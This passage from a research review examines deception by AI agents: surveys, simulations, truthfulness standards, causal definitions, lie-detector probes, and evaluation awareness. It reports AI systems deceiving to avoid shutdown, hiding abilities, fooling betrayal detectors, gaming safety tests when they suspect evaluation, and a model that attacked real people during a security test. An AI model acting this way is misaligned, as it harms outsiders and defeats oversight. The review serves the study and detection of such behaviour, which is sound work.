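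In the marketing story, the machine presents a worse deal as a better one without saying anything false. It exploits many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the deceiver was an AI system instead of a human, and how much it rose with each extra point of self-reported religiosity.

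| Rating | Effect of AI deceiver (standard error) | Effect per point of religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| The deceiver's conduct is permissible | +0.02 (0.18) | +0.21 |
| Using the deceiver's services is permissible | +0.04 (0.21) | +0.28 |
| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 (0.21) | +0.37 |
| Willingness to acquire its services | +0.03 (0.21) | +0.31 |
| Responsibility of the beneficiary | −0.53 (0.19) | +0.37 |
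| Responsibility of the deceiver | −0.30 (0.18) | +0.24 |

Only the beneficiary's responsibility differed significantly between human and AI deceivers. People who profit from deception may therefore escape some of the blame by having an AI do it, which gives them a reason to delegate it. The standard error rules out a difference in permissibility of more than about 0.4 points in either direction. Surprisingly, participants who were the target of the deception did not judge it significantly more harshly.

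These results call for caution. Combining the published coefficients with the sample averages gives a mean rating of roughly 7 out of 10 for both permissibility and trust in the deceiver, which is surprisingly high for agents meant to mislead. Religious participants also found the deception more acceptable and trusted the deceiver more, yet held every party more responsible. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest explanations involving religious belief. A simpler possibility is that some people chose high numbers for everything, including their own religiosity. Nearly half of those recruited were not in the final sample, so some careless answers may remain in it, and these would tend to hide real differences between the groups.

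The stories also concern deception for an employer or client, so they offer little evidence about lies meant to help the person deceived. The subject of the lie may matter as well. *If robots could lie, would we be OK with it?* (2024) describes a survey by Andres Rosero and colleagues, who distinguished robots that lie about the outside world, hide an ability, or pretend to one they lack. A lie about the world might protect the listener. Hiding an ability is harder to justify this way, because it also keeps people from supervising the robot.

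Attitudes also change with experience. In research by Mell and colleagues reported in The Psychologist, people became more willing to endorse deceptive tactics after negotiating with a tough software agent that had deceived nobody, and less willing after negotiating with a fair one. If hard bargaining by some agents leads people to want deceptive agents of their own, the approval found in surveys partly results from the competition that a rule would have to restrain.

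If a language model decides whether to lie, its judgment may differ from people's. Rogers et al. (2024) asked people and several language models whether a robot should lie. Most models answered much as people did in a high-risk scenario, but their answers and explanations generally did not match people's in low-risk ones, where most white lies would occur.

### Feigned agreement in social networks

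Surveys cannot show what happens when many agents tell such lies. Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, simulated this with agents that hold opinions between −1 and +1 and report them to their neighbours. Links strengthen when neighbours appear to agree honestly, and weaken when disagreement comes with deception. Agents who share a mutual neighbour always tell each other the truth. To anyone else, a speaker reports

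e × (own opinion) ± (1 − e) × (listener's public opinion)

where e is the level of honesty, from 0 to 1. A prosocial liar uses the plus sign and moves its report towards the listener's view. An antisocial liar uses the minus sign and moves it towards the opposite view.

| Honesty | Prosocial lies | Antisocial lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Two large communities with weak links between them | Small communities, weakly connected |
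| 0 | Many small, tight communities, weakly linked by liars | Almost every agent is isolated |

Prosocial lies also slightly reduced the number of undecided agents, while antisocial lies increased it. Iñiguez and colleagues conclude that some lies may hold a society together. But in their own results, the two large communities broke up when prosocial liars became completely dishonest.

The labels "prosocial" and "antisocial" can also mislead. Suppose a speaker has opinion 0.8 and a listener has public opinion 0.6. At zero honesty, the antisocial speaker reports −0.6, pretending to disagree with a listener it agrees with. Few selfish liars would do that. A deceiver that wants to exploit a cooperator pretends to be like its victim, which this model counts as a *prosocial* lie. The simulation therefore shows that feigned agreement preserves relationships, but not that those relationships benefit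 both sides.

The study by Iñiguez and colleagues does not show that prosocial lying would last either. They fixed each population's kind of lying and level of honesty and did not study how these would evolve, which they left for later work.

### Machines that pass as people

Deception could also help artificial agents promote fairness. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better at getting people to cooperate when they hid that they were bots, and did worse than humans when they disclosed it.

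Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, model such a situation with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of 1, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. When simulated people copy successful players and don't know what others have accepted before, they end up offering nothing and accepting anything. Cimpeanu and Stewart add a minority of artificial agents that reward fairness. These agents are more likely to accept generous offers, and they try to offer each person the least that person will accept, so people gain by demanding more.

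Three outcomes are possible. The population may become fairer, stay as unfair as before, or reach a state in which people make fair offers that satisfy the artificial agents but reject each other's offers, because they have learned to demand more than other people propose. Setting the artificial agents' cutoff at an even split rules out the third outcome.

The proposal works only if the artificial agents enforce their cutoff strictly. Suppose one partner in ten is artificial and the cutoff is an offer of 0.25, which these agents accept half the time. According to the paper's formula, the fairer state exists only if their acceptance rate rises steeply, from about 7% for an offer of 0.20 to about 93% for an offer of 0.30.

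Deception becomes possible once artificial agents can choose whether to tell people that they are artificial. In the ultimatum game, they often earn more by disclosing this. They always do if people respond by making larger offers or becoming more predictable, and nothing else changes.

The result is less favourable in a repeated donation game, where players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. Cimpeanu and Stewart ask what fraction of all simple strategies would give a person an acceptable share of the joint payoff. When the recipient gains 1.5 times what the helper gives up and the person demands 40% of the joint payoff, only about 0.01% of strategies qualify, and disclosure usually reduces that further. This rarity matters for an agent that searches at random, but a designer who can work out which strategies qualify needs only one. The disadvantage of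 disclosure also depends on how people are assumed to react to it, and it can disappear if they become less demanding or cooperate more productively with a known machine.

### Consent and lost trust

A person cannot consent to a particular lie without learning that it is a lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this problem with medicine, where doctors once routinely withheld bad news. Support for this practice has fallen among doctors and patients, and courts have protected the right to know. In the British case *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation.

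One reply is that people can agree in advance to a kind of deception, as they do when they play poker or watch a magician. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh describes such deception as a joint performance, which is acceptable when the participants' values and expectations align. An assistant could ask permission to tell white lies about food. But a user who agreed would have reason to doubt everything the assistant said about food, including its true warnings.

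That loss of credibility is the second objection. Placebos depend on patients' trust in their doctors, so they stop working if patients learn that doctors often prescribe them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this *cumulative harm*, because each lie may look harmless even though the practice as a whole is not. Defenders can point to research, cited by Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, in which prosocial lies increased people's trust in the liar's kindness, but the lies also damaged trust in the liar's integrity. An agent that reports facts, such as a rescue robot, depends mainly on trust in its integrity.

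Medical ethics offers a possible compromise. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite guidance that permits placebos only in rare cases where they are known to work well for the condition, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs a prescription. Comparable rules for AI would have to permit a lie only when the honest alternatives are ineffective or risky, and at least two of the lies in the rescue scenarios would probably fail that test.

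### A strict standard of truthfulness

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose a standard that leaves no room for kind intentions. They distinguish two properties:

- An AI system is *honest* if it states only what it believes.
- It is *truthful* if it states only what is true.

They prefer to base rules on truthfulness because outsiders can check a statement against the facts without deciding what a machine believes. A rule that required only honesty would also reward a system for coming to believe falsehoods that were useful to it.

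No system can always be right, so the proposed rule forbids only *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. The rule applies regardless of the speaker's motive or the harm done. Harm is hard to trace, and some victims never discover that anyone misled them.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people. AI systems are easier to monitor, and society may care less about protecting their freedom to lie. AI systems can also tell millions of people different things, so a deceptive one could lie to those who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth. The people best able to expose the lie would then never hear it.

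The rule would forbid the robot's claim about the blocked door, because the robot's own map shows that it is false. But it would allow the marketing machine's statements, because they are all true. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but consider that requirement too vague to enforce at first. As a partial remedy, they propose letting users ask follow-up questions, which a truthful machine would have to answer correctly. For example, a user could ask whether a trusted third party would consider the machine's last statement misleading.

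An obvious objection to the rule is that it also forbids lies that would do good. Under Evans and colleagues' standard, an AI system almost never has to reveal anything, so it can stay silent instead of lying. Silence works only if the system uses it consistently. If an assistant tells every healthy patient "you're fine" and refuses to answer the others, the refusal reveals the bad news, so it would have to refuse to answer healthy patients too.

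Another objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as false, and a government or company could use that power for censorship or propaganda. In response, Evans and colleagues suggest that the rules should target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional views, and not tie judges closely to earlier decisions. These measures reduce the danger, but they depend on the same institutions that might be captured.

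### Can permitted lies shelter selfish ones?

An exception for well-meant lies lets selfish liars pose as well-meaning ones. Deceivers in the earlier models passed as cooperators, but with this exception, those who were caught would admit the lie and claim a good motive.

Suppose a selfish lie gains G, comes to light with probability d, and then leads to a fine F. If the liar can persuade the judge that it meant well with probability m, the exception still deters it only if

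d(1 − m)F > G

With G = 1, d = 0.5 and F = 3, the expected fine without an exception is 1.5, which is enough to deter selfish lying. If 40% of selfish liars can pass as well-meaning, the expected fine falls to 0.9, which is less than G, so selfish agents gain by lying. With these values, the exception preserves deterrence only if fewer than a third of selfish liars pass as well-meaning. Raising the fine to 3.4 would restore deterrence in the 40% case, but judges will also mistake some well-meant lies for selfish ones, and the agents that the exception was meant to protect would then face the larger fine.

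Agents that copy whoever earns more would make this worse, because they would copy selfish liars with convincing excuses. Lies that benefit both sides are more likely to last. In the simulations by Capraro and colleagues, such lies could persist because the listener had no reason to stop believing them. But a listener that benefits from most of the lies it hears will also keep believing the occasional selfish one.

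Requiring the agent to reveal every permitted lie soon afterwards could help to separate the two kinds. Like the costly signals discussed earlier, the requirement would work because selfish agents would lose more by complying. An agent that lied to win a contract would have to give the victim grounds to cancel it, while a robot that shortened an explanation during a rescue would lose much less by correcting it later. The survey results suggest that the requirement would also discourage many well-meant lies, since approval of white lies fell when people expected the lies to be discovered. The requirement would also depend on the agent reporting its lies truthfully, or on records that it cannot alter.

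No one has tested whether such a rule would be stable in a population of learning agents. Isaac and Bridewell's proposal, in which the machine judges whether its own goal is prosocial, seems most at risk of instability, because an observer sees the lie but not the goal behind it. A strict ban avoids that difficulty but also rules out some helpful lies.

### What the law forbids, and how to handle the research

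According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the EU's AI Act bans the sale or deployment of AI systems whose deceptive methods substantially distort how people behave and do them significant harm. The ban therefore probably does not cover a white lie that leads someone to eat more vegetables. It could cover a deceptive sales agent if its customers suffered significant losses.

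The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the exemption covers systems built only to study deceptive stimuli. Starace and colleagues think researchers need this freedom, because deception can emerge in models that nobody trained to deceive, and studying how it works requires building examples of it. But they know of no established framework for doing this research safely, so they propose one modelled on the biosafety levels used for research on pathogens.

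| Level | What the research involves | Main added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal risk | Deception that researchers reveal at once or confine to a simple game | Ethics approval, documentation, consent where applicable |
| 2, moderate risk | Longer deception in a bounded setting, with recoverable harm | Isolated code, access logs, limits on published detail |
| 3, high risk | Methods that transfer easily to other settings, or could cause significant or lasting harm | Detection and mitigation methods developed alongside the deception, automatic shutdown thresholds, outside review |
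| 4, maximum risk | Methods designed to evade detection, or harm that nobody can reverse | Vetted staff, notice to government, independent security audits, restricted publication |

Reviewers score a project from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: the number of ethical principles it could compromise, the severity of the possible harm, how reversible that harm is, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the project's level. One of the paper's examples scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so it is at level 3, although its average is 2.

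The rating does not depend on the researchers' intentions. A companion robot that told comforting lies to people with dementia could score high for vulnerability even if its purpose was kind. Aitchison and colleagues' hidden-role game Rescue the General rates low, at level 1, because its method for misleading observers needs a small set of visible actions and known roles. Starace and colleagues assign level 4 to a study in which language models shifted the interpretation of legislation without stating falsehoods, a risk that a rule against false statements alone would miss.

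The authors assigned the scores themselves, so it is unclear whether independent reviewers would agree on them. The framework covers research but not finished products. From level 3 upwards, it requires anyone who builds a deceptive ability to develop ways to detect it as well. This is its most useful requirement, but it may be the hardest to meet. In Pittaras's food game, agents that trained against a betrayal detector apparently learned to fool it, so a detector developed alongside a deceptive agent would need testing on agents that had never trained against it.

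## Testing whether an agent deceives and whether its deception would last

Enforcing a rule against deceptive agents requires a way to show that an agent deceives. Testing whether its deception would last requires a different experiment, because an agent may deceive constantly even though honest rivals would soon replace it. An honest population may also have no defence against a deceiver that has not yet appeared.

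### Defining deception by what agents would have done

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define deception through behaviour, so that a researcher does not have to settle whether machines have minds. A *structural causal game* is a diagram of which variables affect which others, where chance sets some variables and agents choose others. With such a model, one can work out what an agent would have done if it had known something different. The definition has three parts:

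- An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false.
- An agent *intends* to influence another's decision if that influence is the reason for its choice. Had the effect already been certain, it would have chosen something else.
- An agent *deceives* a target about a claim if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the claim, the claim is false, and the agent does not believe it.

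Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The definition applies to a weak signaller as follows:

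1. The target doesn't attack, just as if it knew the signaller was strong. Had it known the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
2. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2. It defends in order to prevent the attack, so it intends to influence the target's decision.
3. The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on being strong. By this definition, it doesn't believe that it is strong.

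The definition excludes accidents. If a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield to another submarine but noise garbles the message, it has misled the other submarine without intending to. A tennis umpire who mistakenly sees an out ball as in, and calls it in, causes a false belief but also holds that belief.

The third step can count an honest mistake as deception, though. Suppose a seller sincerely thinks a product is safe but would have called it safe anyway. The seller's behaviour doesn't depend on the product's safety, so the seller does not "believe" the claim. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. They also treat belief as all-or-nothing, so the target in the war game counts as deceived even if it knows there is a 10% chance that the signaller is weak.

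The survey *AI Deception* does not require intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and responds to it rationally in a way that benefits the sender. Suppose a faulty translation changes a bidder's "21 days" to "12 days" and the bidder wins the contract as a result. This would be deception under the survey's definition but not under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires intention.

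Researchers can also check whether a game rewards deception before any agent plays it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, imagine an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. It chooses whether to help people, and a person then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it does not, and gains or loses 1 depending on whether its action suits its type. An unaligned system therefore gets 9 by helping and staying on, and −9 by refusing and being shut down. In the equilibrium they study, both types help and the person never shuts the system down, although a person who could see its type would do so half the time. Because of that difference, the incentive counts as one to deceive. With even odds, the person does equally well either way, so if aligned systems were slightly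 rarer, the person would do better to shut down every system that helped.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* extends this work to language models, including models that aim to be rated truthful by an evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes, such a model does best by stating whatever the evaluator thinks is true. The researchers derive criteria for deception from the diagram of the game and show in experiments that their results can help reduce deception in language models and reinforcement-learning agents.

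The definition suggests testing agents' promises by rerunning a conversation with one fact changed. To find out whether the partners believed a promise to pay into a pool, a researcher can tell them the sender's private plan and see whether they pay less. To find out why the sender made the promise, the researcher can tell it that the others have already paid and cannot withdraw. If it still makes the promise, getting their coins was probably not the reason. In the first test, the GPT agents in the restaurant game described earlier would probably not change their behavior, since they ordered the expensive dish whatever the others announced.

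### How reliable the detection methods are

Rerunning conversations is slow, so most researchers use quicker methods. The simplest is to compare what a model states under pressure with what it states otherwise, as the MASK benchmark does with 1,000 scenarios. In one, which *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reproduces, the model plays an Apple customer service representative who must protect the company's image. A customer demands a yes-or-no answer about whether investigators linked Apple to forced labour.

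*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores on the MASK benchmark of about 45% for the model it assesses and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the first model's other answers may have been evasive rather than lies, because MASK counts evasive answers separately.

These scores may not predict how a model behaves in a game. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as impostors in a version of Among Us and finds no statistically significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out. A model could also be honest about facts yet good at a game whose rules call for bluffing.

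To check whether an agent is lying, a second model can read the agent's reasoning, or a *probe* can be used to detect signs of lying in its internal activity. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared such methods on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Guessing scores 0.50.

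| Detector | What it examines | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe fails partly because of where the researchers set the threshold. It still scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time (its AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. But a threshold that suits ordinary conversations misses most of these lies or flags too many honest answers.

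A judge model that read the reasoning did better on the trained liars, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had made its task easier by discarding transcripts in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. In Yuan and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, a model that read the reasoning did no better than chance at recognising deceptive recommendations.

Cooney and colleagues had good reason to use that filter. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it or just repeat it by reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. One of the models they trained to lie believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model used feminine endings. It held the belief in the behavioural sense, since the translation depended on it. On new questions of this kind, the gender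 models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

Probes may also detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on three sets of questions that set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions would classify the wrong sum as honest. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe that the researchers trained on more varied data passed them all. Confusing honesty with obedience matters in games because an agent told to maximise its payoff may be following instructions when it lies.

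All these tests also concern statements of fact. In a social dilemma, the most important lies are about what the agent will do, and a probe that detects incorrect arithmetic may not detect a promise the agent doesn't intend to keep.

An unreliable detector can still measure how common lies are, provided its error rates are known. If it flags a share *t* of lies and a share *f* of honest messages, and *m* is the share of all messages that it flags, then

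share of lies = (m − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies (t = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages (f = 0.05). If it flags 12.5% of all messages, then about 10% are lies. If the agents lie just as often but in an unfamiliar way, and the detector catches only 30% of those lies, it will flag 7.5% of messages. A researcher who still assumed t = 0.8 would then estimate that only 3.3% of messages were lies.

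Selection makes this worse, because agents that escape detection earn more and others copy them. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a vote on what studies of deception detectors should report, held at a February 2026 workshop of about 25 researchers. Most wanted evidence that a detector works outside its training data. Only 2 of 16 would have required evidence that it still works after an agent is trained against it, mainly because others saw this as a major research question of its own. That question may be the most important one for determining whether deception is stable.

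### An invasion test

A researcher can test whether deception would last by having agents of each type play against their own type and every other type, averaging the payoffs in each pairing, and checking whether a rare newcomer of one type would earn more than established agents of another.

Suppose honest and deceptive agents exchange promises in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Honest agents stop cooperating once they notice a broken promise. After 50 matches of each kind, the average payoffs per round, with standard errors, are:

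| | Against an honest agent | Against a deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 2.7 ± 0.10 | 0.5 ± 0.05 |
| Deceptive agent | 3.0 ± 0.20 | 1.0 ± 0.03 |

A rare honest agent among deceivers earns 0.5 less than they do (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.61), so honest agents can't spread from small numbers. A rare deceiver among honest agents seems to earn 0.3 more than they do, but the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.74, so the experiment has not shown whether deceivers can spread from small numbers.

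The uncertainty affects the forecast. If deceivers are 0.3 ahead, they take over from any starting mix, but if they are 0.1 behind, honesty wins whenever more than 83% of agents start out honest. With 200 matches of each kind and the same averages, the interval would narrow to between 0.08 and 0.52, which would rule out deceivers being behind. The researcher should count matches, not rounds, because one early betrayal affects every later round of the same match.

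As in the mixed restaurant groups, the deceivers here both lie and defect, so the test also needs agents that defect openly. An open defector among deceivers would get a payoff of about 1.0, the same as the deceivers, so open defection could spread by drift. If deceiving lowered an agent's payoff at all, open defectors would replace the deceivers, as in McNally and Jackson's model. Deception would have looked stable in a test with only two types of agent.

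Estimating payoff tables from simulated play is called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, and a few researchers have applied it to language models. *Game of Phones* (2026) describes models playing phone scammers and the "baiters" who try to frustrate them. It averages the scammer's payoff over all the turns in which each pair of strategies occurred, calculates the equilibrium, and compares it with how the models played. But the models chose when to use each strategy, which can bias these averages. For example, if a scammer asks for bank details only once the target seems convinced, the request will look more effective than it would be at the start of a call. Assigning each agent a type in advance, as in an invasion test, reduces this bias.

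Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to an invasion test with their agents that write programs. They told three types of Kimi K2 agent to maximise their payoffs, one cooperatively, one deceptively and one with no guidance on how. They then built a payoff table for the three types and applied replicator dynamics to it. In the Coin Game, the agents without guidance tended to take over from almost any starting mix, so deceptive instructions were not an advantage there. However, the types were defined by their instructions, and an agent without guidance could still deceive.

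In one of its seven tournaments, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* puts a randomly playing agent back into the population in every phase, so agents always have an alternative to copy. Other tournaments vary the chance that a match ends after each round from 10% to 75%, which tests whether a result depends on how long the agents expect the match to last. A test of whether deceivers can invade a population could use both methods, adding new deceivers in each phase instead of the random agent.

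### What can distort the results

Some test prompts invite a model to lie. In one common method, used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), researchers instruct a model to deceive and count a lie whenever it gets wrong a question that it otherwise answers correctly. This produces clean labels but shows only that the model can lie on request. The FAR.AI workshop rated such transcripts among the less informative tests. It preferred social deception games and contests in which one team trains a model to deceive and another tries to catch it. It helps to report results from a neutral prompt alongside those from a permissive one, as the bidding study did.

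Language models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat the textbook answer when they recognise the game. Researchers can disguise it with a new story and new payoffs, but changing the payoffs can also change behaviour. Scaling up every payoff by the same factor leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it makes imitators respond more strongly to payoff differences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) therefore calculates what a population of simple imitators would do at each of ten payoff scales, and compares language models with that baseline instead of assuming that behaviour should stay the same.

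If an outcome depends on the prompt's wording, running the same prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that wording only. It is better to spread the runs over many wordings and treat the variation among them as part of the error.

Pairwise tables can be misleading when agents play in larger groups. A deceiver that does well among four honest agents may do badly once a second deceiver joins. Testing every group soon becomes impractical as the number of agent types grows, since three types can form 21 different groups of five and six types can form 252. The groups to test first are those with a single newcomer, because the newcomer's results there determine whether an invasion can begin.

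### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best. But the measurement has problems: questions that brought out this ability in one model worked hardly better than chance on others, and every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

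How often models say they may be being tested depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

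Suppose a model expresses suspicion that it is being tested in 96% of 500 promise games, leaving only 20 in which it does not. If it deceives in two of those 20, the estimated deception rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. Those 20 games may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having simpler stories.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which in some cases made it more likely to misbehave when given an opportunity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos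 5.2, evidence from the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company barely estimates how the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

Researchers could measure the effect of awareness in a promise game by suppressing it in a random half of the matches and comparing the payoff tables for the two halves. This requires access to the model's internals, and the suppression might change other behaviour.

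### Is it acceptable to tempt agents?

Most tests of deception give an agent a reason to deceive. One objection is that a lie told under extreme temptation is poor evidence of ordinary conduct, much as a sting operation can cause a crime that would not otherwise have happened. This objection justifies varying the temptation and reporting the results at each level, but it doesn't justify avoiding tests.

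A stronger objection is that tests can harm outsiders. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included tighter control of internet access and monitoring tests as they run. A promise game between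 artificial agents does not need internet access.

Researchers also deceive the agents they test, as Bhandary and colleagues did in their conflict game. Models that later train on accounts of such experiments have a reason to doubt what researchers tell them, even when it is true. Transcripts of successful deception could teach later models how to deceive. Tempting agents to deceive seems acceptable in a closed game with artificial partners, as long as the transcripts stay out of training data, because the alternative is to discover the deception after people have begun to rely on the agent. If the partners are people, they should consent beforehand and be told the truth afterwards.

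### Scoring a system that may tell some lies

A single honesty score does not work for a system that is allowed to tell certain lies. Suppose a rule permits lying in 100 of 1,000 test situations. One system lies in 90 of those 100 and in 9 of the other 900. Another lies in none of the 100 and in 99 of the 900. Both are truthful 90.1% of the time, although the second breaks the rule eleven times as often.

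The most important score is the rate of forbidden lies, which is 1% for the first system and 11% for the second. Even a system that tells no forbidden lies in 900 attempts could have a true rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations. Permitted lies need a separate score for how much they improve on the best honest message.

Testers should also check whether the agent respects the reason for the exception. They can write two versions of each situation, one where the lie helps the listener and one where it helps only the agent. An agent that lies equally often in both is not using the exception as intended. An invasion test should include selfish liars that claim good motives.

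Finally, the rule has to specify how to classify evasive answers. MASK counts them separately, while DeceptionBench, according to *Just Ask Jev* (2026), treats them as deceptive if they serve a deceptive goal. This choice would determine almost the entire score in the Among Us games described earlier, where nearly all the deception was evasive.
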